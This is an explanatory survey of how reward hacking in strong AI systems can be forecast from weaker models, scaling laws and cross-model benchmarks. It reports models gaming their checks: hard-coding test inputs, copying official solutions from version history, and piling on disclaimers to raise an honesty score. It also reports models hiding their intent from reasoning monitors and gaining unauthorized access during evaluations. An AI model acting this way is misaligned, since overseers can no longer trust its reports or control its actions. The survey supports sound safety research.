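# Predicting reward hacking of strong systems from tests on weaker systems

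## What is being forecast, and from which weaker system

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, without doing the intended task. People do it too, and Baker, Huizinga and colleagues recount an example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In 1902 the government of Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying citizens for each rat tail they handed in. Some people began farming rats for their tails, and the city ended up with more rats than before.

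AI developers face the same problem because they train their systems on scores, and a score rarely captures everything they want. Before building a system, they would like to know whether it will hack its score, but they can only test systems that already exist, such as a smaller model, one from a shorter training run, or last year's release. Forecasting reward hacking means using the behavior of these weaker systems to predict how a stronger one will behave.

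Most of the recent evidence comes from programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents (language models that write, run and edit code) on 30 large programming tasks. For each task, the agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, but not a second, held-out set. For a database, the visible tests check each kind of query feature alone, and the held-out tests combine several features in one query, as a real user would. A program that meets the specification passes both sets. Asked for a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs, which passes the tests it has stored but cannot compile any other program.

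### Proxy reward, true reward and the hack rate

The compiler has two scores. The proxy reward, $R$, is the score that training or selection increases, here the share of visible tests that the compiler passes. The true reward, $R^*$, which some papers call the gold reward, measures what the designers wanted, and they hold it out of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of proxy rewards: a model fitted to human preferences, another AI system acting as judge, and an automatic checker of code or mathematics. According to the paper, all three reduce many human wishes to one number and lose some of them.

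A policy is the trained system viewed as a rule $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each possible output $a$ for a task $x$. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For a coding agent, a rollout may include many file edits and commands before anything is scored.

These terms let a researcher define a hack as a solution with $R$ above one threshold and $R^*$ below another. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, use $R \geq 0.8$ and $R^* < 0.1$, where both rewards run from 0 to 1. They call a solution with $R \geq 0.8$ and a true reward between 0.1 and 0.8 "narrow-honest", meaning a real attempt that misses some cases. Without this middle category, every bug that the visible tests miss would count as a hack. Zhao and colleagues subtract the held-out pass rate from the visible one, so their measure also rises when agents lack the skill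 to make the features work together.

Measurements of true reward can also be wrong. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld held back up to ten test cases per programming problem and read the suspicious solutions by hand. Some legitimate programs failed a held-out test because they were slow or missed an edge case. In three other cases, an agent's shortcut passed every visible and held-out test without solving the general problem.

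The hack rate, the share of rollouts that use an exploit, depends on both the policy and the tasks, so a rate quoted without its tasks predicts very little. Gabor and colleagues found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded answers in 0.7% of 145 well-posed problems, but in four of nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an automatic check flagged most runs on one benchmark, while no agent hacked on a set of competition mathematics problems. Difficulty also matters, as the frontier models in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tended to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of deriving them.

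How often should anyone expect the two rewards to come apart? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict formal answer. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average under $R$, with later rewards possibly discounted. They call $R$ and $R^*$ hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

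$$J_R(\pi) < J_R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R^*}(\pi) > J_{R^*}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the latter. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom removes the conflict, as long as the robot follows fixed plans.

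The conflict returns if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom on 60% of days and idles on the rest averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states and actions. When all policies are allowed, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

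That condition is very demanding, and few proxies in practice will meet it. But Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem establishes that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether training leads to such a change.

### How reinforcement learning raises the odds of a hack

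Reinforcement learning trains a policy by sampling attempts, scoring them and making the better-scoring ones more probable. In a common version for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each training step draws a group of rollouts for the same task and compares every rollout with the rest of its group. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, approximate the comparison as

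$$a_r = \frac{q_r - \mu}{\max(\sigma, \epsilon)},$$

where $q_r$ is the proxy reward of rollout $r$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the model so that outputs like those with positive $a_r$ become more probable and outputs like those with negative $a_r$ less so.

In their experiments, code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for either passing the real tests or getting through a loophole. In a group of 16 rollouts with one hack and fifteen failures that compile, the hack scores 3.5 against a group average of about 0.69. This gives the hack $a_r \approx 3.9$ and each failure about −0.26, so training strongly reinforces the single hack. If eight of the fifteen had solved the problem properly, the hack and the honest solutions would each get about 0.88, because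 the formula depends only on the score.

Training can reinforce a hack only if at least one rollout in the group hacks. The spread of an exploit therefore depends on how often the policy samples it, and also on how often the policy solves the task honestly. Baker and colleagues observed this process at full scale while OpenAI trained a frontier reasoning model. Once a general hack had emerged, reinforcement quickly spread it to nearly every training environment.

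### What "weaker" can mean

A weaker system may fall short of the stronger one in several respects, and each calls for its own extrapolation.

The most obvious kind of weaker system is a smaller model, one with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A developer can train a small model and use its behaviour to predict what a larger one will do. Deng and colleagues used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. They used the small model only to learn how hacking spreads during training, and sampled the large model itself to measure its starting behaviour. This seems wise, since models of different sizes may begin with quite different hack rates.

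The weaker system can also be an earlier checkpoint of the same model, a copy saved partway through training. The forecast then extrapolates over training steps, and it can be badly wrong. In the coding experiments of Beigi and colleagues, a test near step 100 would have found the true pass rate at its peak of 0.49. It then fell to 0.12 while the proxy pass rate rose to 0.86.

Optimization pressure, meaning how hard the proxy is pushed, can rise without training. A developer can draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, so a system that picks from 4 outputs is weaker in this sense than one that picks from 400. The policy stays fixed, and the forecaster extrapolates from smaller to larger numbers of samples. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues let agents search longer for better code, the most severe gaps between visible and held-out results grew in several settings.

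In robotics and simulated control, researchers can create a weaker system by giving it coarser actions or adding noise to its observations. For example, the weaker system might have five steering positions for a simulated car, while the stronger one has five hundred. The forecaster then extrapolates from low precision to high, but has little reason to trust a smooth curve, because a system cannot carry out some exploits at all until its control is fine enough.

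Earlier releases are easy to test, but the results are hard to interpret because successive products differ in size, training data, training method and much else. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer any general effect of scale from hack rates across models. Among the models that Gabor and colleagues ran on well-posed problems, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked far more than the rest. Extrapolating from Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 would have predicted a further increase for Sonnet 4, but its hack rate was lower than Sonnet 3.7's.

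Sometimes the tested system is the same one that will be deployed, but the test covers far fewer rollouts than deployment will. If a policy hacks in one out of 10,000 rollouts, a test of 500 rollouts has about a 95% chance of showing no hacks, while a million rollouts in deployment will contain about 100 hacks. The forecast then extrapolates to the tail of a distribution rather than to a more capable system.

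A system can be weaker in any of these senses and still hack as much as the stronger one, or more. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in models with lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, though part of that difference may be due to lack of skill.

### Four questions for a forecast

The narrowest question is whether a given exploit will appear. The forecaster must already have the exploit in mind, and can then plant it on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants exploitable flaws in 89 command-line tasks, with prompts that reveal progressively more about them. If a model fails to use an exploit even after a full description, its clean record on the ordinary task is weak evidence of how a successor that can use the exploit will behave.

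How often the exploit will appear is a separate question, and it matters because one hack in a million rollouts may be tolerable where one in ten is not. Estimating that rate requires tasks that resemble those of real use. A forecast can also cover when hacking will begin. Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which the hack rate reaches a threshold, which they set at half of all rollouts. They forecast a distribution over steps because runs with the same training recipe have different onsets.

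The fourth question, which unknown exploits will appear, is by far the hardest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two examples from the training of its Mythos Preview model. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it kept raising its score on a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Someone listing possible exploits beforehand would probably not have included either one.

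| Question | Methods that address it | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Will a given exploit appear? | Giving a weak model hints; handicapping a strong model; probing for early knowledge of the exploit | A description of the exploit and a way to detect it |
| How often? | Fitting trends; estimating rare events from few samples | Tasks that resemble real use |
| When in training? | Simulating training from smaller runs; probing checkpoints | Step-by-step records of earlier runs |
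| Which unknown exploits? | Comparing the new policy with a trusted one | A weaker policy that people have checked and found acceptable |

The last row offers only a limited forecast. Comparing a new policy with a trusted one can flag behaviour that looks out of place, but it requires at least an early version of the new policy and does not identify the exploit in advance.

### Why forecast at all

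Waiting to see whether a strong system hacks can waste days of training. Anthropic dealt with the Mythos Preview problem by rolling back three days of it. A single run also doesn't show when hacking usually starts. Deng and colleagues used roughly 9,000 GPU-hours on 325 runs, all with models that are tiny by current standards, and nobody repeats a frontier training run even ten times to answer this question.

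Developers try to remove loopholes beforehand, but they miss some, so the forecast is still needed. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them and filter or fix their flaws. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Tests on the finished model can also miss problems. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment that severe.

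Developers also can't safely rely on punishing the hacks they detect. Baker and colleagues withheld reward from any rollout in which a monitoring model detected a hack from the agent's written reasoning. The agent then hacked less, but still at a significant rate, and its reasoning stopped showing the intent to hack, so the monitor caught almost none of the remaining hacks. This also makes forecasts less reliable, because they start from measured hack rates, which are too low when the monitor misses hidden hacks.

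## Extending a curve from light to heavy optimization

A forecaster can measure true reward while optimization is light, fit a curve to the measurements and extend it. The best-known formulas for this come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They predict average true reward, not how often a system hacks its reward. True reward at first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Gao et al. call this second stage overoptimization, and the forecaster wants to know where it begins.

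### KL divergence and best-of-n

The curve needs a horizontal axis that measures optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy $\pi_0$ it started as:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}.$$

The fraction is the factor by which output $a$ has become more probable, and the sum averages its natural logarithm over the new policy's outputs. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0. If the new policy always gives one output that the old policy gave 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against its square root, $d$.

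One of their two ways of applying pressure was to pick the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, which is called best-of-n sampling. Its KL follows from $n$ alone. Rank all outputs by proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ samples then has rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

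Taking the best of 6 samples gives a KL of about 1, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. The formula assumes that ties are rare, which isn't true of tasks with short answers. If the starting policy already gives its top-scoring answer 10% of the time, KL levels off at log 10, about 2.3, however many samples one draws. For such cases, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper bound on KL that depends on the selected output's probability under the starting policy.

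### The experiment and the two formulas

Paying people to judge outputs at every point on a curve would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A reward model is a language model adapted to score outputs. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. The small models' scores served as the proxy reward, and the large model's scores served as the true reward. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs.

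They printed the outputs for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower true reward (−0.34 against 0.48). True reward on a single question jumps about as $n$ grows, but the average over many questions rises and falls smoothly. For best-of-n sampling they fitted

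$$R^*(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R^*(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

True reward starts at 0 by definition. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain, and $b$ describes how quickly the gain wears off. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start, but a variant with $\log(1+d)$ extrapolated much worse.

True reward peaks where its derivative with respect to $d$ is zero. For best-of-n, $a - 2bd = 0$ gives $d = a/2b$, where true reward is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$, the peak's location, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, $a - b\log d - b = 0$ gives $d = e^{a/b-1}$, where true reward is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

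Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then sampled up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that the form still held, so this was a real prediction. The extrapolation was shorter than the sample counts suggest, because sixty times as many samples raise $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted curves to low-KL data and extended them, but they had chosen the form after seeing the full curves.

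A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the true reward. In one run, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that this judge rated highest had the same opening line. People might well have rated that checkpoint lower. But true reward can also rise and then fall when it doesn't come from a model's ratings. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for best-of-n on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where true reward is the share of correct answers.

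### Why early data locate the peak poorly

In an example with invented coefficients, two best-of-n curves have $a = 1$, one with $b = 0.25$ and the other with $b = 0.20$.

| Samples $n$ (approx.) | $d$ | True reward, $b = 0.25$ | True reward, $b = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

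At $n = 6$ the curves differ by only 0.05, which noise can easily hide, but one peaks at about 150 samples and the other at about 1,400. The gap is this large because a small change in $b$ moves $d$ at the peak by a quarter, and $n$ grows roughly as the exponential of $d^2$.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know $a$ either. Suppose the true curve is the one with $b = 0.25$, and the forecaster measures true reward at $d = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, where the correct values are 0.44 and 0.75. If the first measurement is 0.02 too high and the second 0.02 too low, the fitted curve peaks at about 24 samples. If the errors are reversed, it peaks at more than 400,000. Gao and colleagues scaled true reward to have a standard deviation of 1, so a simple average needs about 2,500 independent outputs for a standard error of 0.02.

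A small error in locating the peak does little harm, because the curve is flat near the top. Drawing 1,400 samples when 150 would have been best gives 0.94 instead of 1.00, while drawing the estimated 400,000 gives about 0.47.

Reinforcement learning makes the peak even harder to locate. Since log 1 is 0, all curves with the same $a$ pass through the same point at $d = 1$, whatever their $b$. Measurements near $d = 1$ therefore barely constrain $b$, but the location of the peak depends heavily on it. With $a = 1$, the peak is at $d \approx 20$ for $b = 0.25$ and at $d \approx 55$ for $b = 0.20$. Data from before the peak can support the claim that true reward will eventually stop rising, but they can't be used to predict reliably when that will happen.

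### Borrowing coefficients from other models

A forecaster with too little data on one system could take the coefficients from others. Gao and colleagues found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could hold $a$ constant and let only $b$ vary. In both cases $b$ fell as the proxy grew, so larger proxies withstood more optimization. They could use these trends to predict the peak true reward for different proxy sizes.

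The trends have a lower limit. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters predicted the labels barely better than chance and did not fit the trend, so Gao and colleagues excluded them. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were also close to chance, regardless of size. Beyond that threshold, more data helped, but the coefficients followed no simple rule.

Changing the policy's size had surprisingly little effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. If this held generally, a developer could find the KL at the peak with a small policy and use it for a large one.

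True reward probably doesn't peak at the same point for policies of every size. Raychev and colleagues trained four sizes of policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before answering. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A test on the two smallest would have suggested that the largest could safely train for hundreds of steps after it had begun to decline. These peaks are measured in training steps, not KL, so they don't strictly contradict Gao and colleagues. The pattern also depends on the judge, because larger policies reached higher true reward when trained against judges that answered without reasoning first.

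Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set predicts how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does. But when Raychev and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of one judge, the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

### Newer fits and how far they reach

The most thorough refit is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They asked how the best attainable true reward depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which is the relationship that Gao and colleagues couldn't pin down. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve, they proved that the gain grows roughly as

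$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})}.$$

While KL is small, optimization pressure limits the gain, and the formula reproduces the early square-root rise. Once KL exceeds log $M$, the proxy provides no more information, so further optimization does not increase the gain.

The test of the part about $M$ used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log $M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and plain log $M$ explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either form. For the larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better.

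These are fits within the range of the data, and Aouad and colleagues didn't hold back the largest datasets to test a prediction. Still, the height of the peak seems to extrapolate fairly well, because the choice between the two formulas makes only a modest difference. If both agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, then at 300 million the square-root version predicts 1.85 times the original rise and the logarithm predicts 2.1 times.

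The best $n$ is harder to predict. Aouad and colleagues found it for each proxy by looking at true reward, which a forecaster doesn't have. Their theory helps only a little. The upper and lower bounds on the gain differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, but because $n$ depends exponentially on KL, they only place the best $n$ between roughly $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$. For $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, ignoring constants, that is between 550 and 300,000 samples.

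Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula based on policy size, judge size and type of judge that explained 95% of the variation across 16 configurations. They present it as a description of those configurations, not a prediction for new ones.

Gao and colleagues also made a prediction about retraining the reward model along the way, which later work has partly tested. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, total true reward is

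$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k),$$

so retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail once $k$ was large enough. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), overoptimization did shrink from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after only three.

The general shape also appears with newer kinds of proxy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a grade against a written list of criteria as the proxy. On one set of medical questions, true reward peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On a set of science questions, true reward fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. These results support the expectation of a peak, but they do not test either formula.

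### Changing the training algorithm

Even when the same formula fits two optimization algorithms, its fitted values may differ. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so a peak measured with low-compute best-of-n sampling can't be assumed to occur at the same $d$ in a reinforcement learning run. The two methods' curves are more similar when true reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning peaks at a higher true reward.

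*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, with no separate reward model. The task was summarization, and GPT-4's preferences served as the true reward. Performance again rose and then fell, and many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. This is a problem for extrapolation because the two formulas predict different declines after the peak. The best-of-n formula returns to zero at twice the peak's $d$, and the reinforcement-learning formula at 2.7 times.

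Policy size mattered a great deal here. The model with 1 billion parameters overoptimized almost immediately, while the one with 6.9 billion was much less prone to it. This may still be consistent with the earlier results, because without a separate reward model the policy also serves as the proxy, so a larger policy means a larger proxy.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Both formulas assume that we can roughly predict true reward from $d$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this assumption can fail completely. The paper treats proxy reward as true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

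Suppose the starting policy produces an error above 10,000 in one rollout out of a trillion, and the new policy does so in one out of 1,000 but otherwise behaves as before. Average proxy reward rises by more than 10, while true reward barely changes. The KL divergence is about 0.02, roughly a tenth of what results from picking the better of two samples, so the new policy is very close to the starting policy on Gao and colleagues' axis. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, proxy reward can be arbitrarily high at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

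They also found that as selection pushes proxy reward ever higher, average true reward returns to its starting value if the errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail. Gao and colleagues' formulas instead predict that it falls without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy-tailed errors, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 13, and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they couldn't search all possible sequences. They also proved that light-tailed errors should not cause overoptimization if they are independent of true reward, yet Gao and colleagues did measure declines. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation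 is that the errors aren't independent, and that outputs with large errors tend to be bad.

A proxy with a maximum score can't have a heavy tail in this sense. The share of visible tests that a program passes never exceeds 1, so this particular failure doesn't affect most coding rewards.

### Exploits that come all at once

Coding rewards can fail in a different way. Suppose the earlier policy, which hacks in one out of 10,000 rollouts, has an exploit that earns more proxy reward than any honest output. Best-of-n selects the exploit with probability $1 - 0.9999^n$, which is 1% for 100 samples, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. Over that range, $d$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.9. A forecaster with data up to $n = 100$ would be fitting a curve almost entirely to honest outputs, and could not tell from it that true reward would later fall.

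Predicting the proxy reward wouldn't help much either. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) uses a small set of samples to estimate the best score in a much larger set, by fitting a bell curve to the top of the score distribution. But a rare exploit that scores above everything else may not fit that curve.

Under best-of-n, average true reward can change direction more than once as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that it changes direction at most once, from rising to falling or the reverse, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. That condition appears to be too broad. Suppose that, ranked by proxy reward, the lowest 90% of outputs are ordinary answers with a true reward of 0.5, the next 9% use a common trick and have a true reward of 0, nearly all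 of the top 1% are excellent answers with a true reward of 1, and the top 0.01% use a rare exploit and have a true reward of 0. Average true reward is then 0.46 for one sample, 0.24 for 20, 0.90 for 1,000 and almost 0 for 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The paper's method for finding the best stopping point also requires true-reward scores, so it can be used to tune a system that someone can already measure but not to forecast the behavior of one that nobody has tested.

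Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolation. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they thought the trends might break once models could. In the example above, the weak policy produces the exploit once in 10,000 outputs, so a large enough sample would reveal it. But if the weak policy can't produce the exploit at all, no amount of sampling from it will show where the curve breaks.

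## Comparing hack rates across model sizes and releases

A forecaster who can't train models can still run many finished ones on the same benchmark, plot each model's hack rate against its release date or ability, and extend the trend to the next model. This requires only ordinary access to the models, but the published trends conflict on whether newer and stronger models hack more or less.

### Building a trend from many models

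For a fair comparison, every model should get the same tasks, tools, time limit and number of attempts, and the same method should detect hacks in all of them. If model $i$ hacks in a share $p_i$ of its rollouts, the forecaster can fit

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \alpha + \beta c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the model's release date or its score on a test of ability. The left side is the log-odds of a hack. Using it keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%, whereas a straight line through the raw rates can leave that range. A positive $\beta$ means that hacking rises with $c$. It is usually best to fit each developer separately, because otherwise a difference between two companies can look like a change over time.

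With commercial releases, $\beta$ also reflects everything besides size that changed between them. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by varying model size on its own, which isn't possible when comparing finished products.

Four recent studies compare enough models to show a trend, though they measure quite different things. Gabor and colleagues (November 2025) and Zhao and colleagues (May 2026) tested coding agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents on longer office-style jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five existing benchmarks.

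| Study | How it detects a hack | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | For the comparison across releases, GPT-5 judges the submitted code | All problems |
| Thaman | Fixed rules search each run's logs for six kinds of exploit | All scored runs, successful or not |
| Zhao and colleagues | No detection of single hacks; held-out pass rate subtracted from visible pass rate | Not a share of runs |
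| Luo and colleagues | Language-model judges look for a deliberate exploit that affected the grade | Tasks that the model passed |

### What the four studies found

Gabor and colleagues first compared seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They later added Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4. Overall, they found no significant trend with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, hacking declined over time. In Anthropic's own tests, which Gabor and colleagues cite, the share of runs flagged by a classifier also fell, from 14% for Sonnet 4 to 1% for Sonnet 4.5. But models that solved more problems tended to hack less, and the problems stayed the same throughout, so Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks.

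Thaman tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's models rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Anthropic's rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0% for the two 4.5 models. A single trend line describes these results poorly, since the correlation between task success and exploit rate across the 13 models is only 0.26. Leaving out the two Claude 4.5 models raises it to 0.61, so the apparent effect of ability depends heavily on which models a study includes.

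Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models with higher MMLU scores because weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and others, and nearly all of them passed almost every visible test. Even strong models had a gap. Claude Code running Opus 4.6, for example, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies.

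This trend mostly reflects how skilled the models are. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. One agent, without trying to cheat, built a database that passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. It had written each query feature separately, so the features couldn't share information. The trend is therefore weak evidence about whether the next model will cheat, though it's useful for predicting whether that model's code will work.

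Luo and colleagues at Scale AI set a much stricter standard. They count a run as a "violation" only if it contains evidence of a specific exploit, the agent's intent to use it, and an effect on the grade. Evidence of intent is not required if the act is deceptive in itself. One language model judges each run, a second tries to overturn the verdict, and a third settles disagreements. Two of the researchers labeled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31. This is reassuring, but the runs on which people agree are probably the easy ones.

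Luo and colleagues found that violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real software projects, rose from 24.5% of tasks for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 73.5% for Claude Fable 5, and from 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex to 68.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In most of these cases, the agent had found the official solution in the project's version history. Violations also rose on most of the other benchmarks, though they started much lower. In later releases, the SWE-Bench Pro rate fell to 11.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

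### Tasks differ in what they let a model exploit

GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68.3% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks but only 4.2% of SWE Atlas tasks, where agents write tests for existing software. Luo and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring function in the first benchmark.

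Changing the environment can shift the hack rate more than changing the model does. Thaman reran the same models after protecting the grading files, tightening the checks and restricting what the agent could read. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If a benchmark's maintainers make such changes between two model releases, a forecaster could easily mistake the effect for an improvement in the newer model.

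The type of task can reverse the ranking of models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked the most on Gabor and colleagues' well-posed problems, but it hacked less than o4-mini and GPT-5 on problems whose tests rejected valid answers. There were too few problems of the second kind to estimate the rates precisely.

### Stronger models have less need to cheat

A model gains less from an exploit on a task it can solve honestly. Newer models can solve more of the tasks in a fixed benchmark, so the overall hack rate can fall even if models cheat more often on the tasks they can't solve. The following table uses invented numbers for two models on 1,000 tasks.

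| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve honestly | 500 | 900 |
| Hacks on those tasks | 10 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Tasks it can't solve honestly | 500 | 100 |
| Hacks on those tasks | 100 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Overall hack rate | 11.0% | 5.8% |

The overall rate falls by almost half, while the rate on unsolved tasks doubles. In symbols, if a model can solve a share $s$ of the tasks, its overall hack rate is

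$$h = s\,h_{\text{solved}} + (1-s)\,h_{\text{unsolved}}.$$

Suppose a developer then gives the stronger model harder tasks and it can solve only half of them. Its hack rate becomes 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%, almost twice the weaker model's rate on the original benchmark. Someone who had extended the downward trend would have predicted less than 6%.

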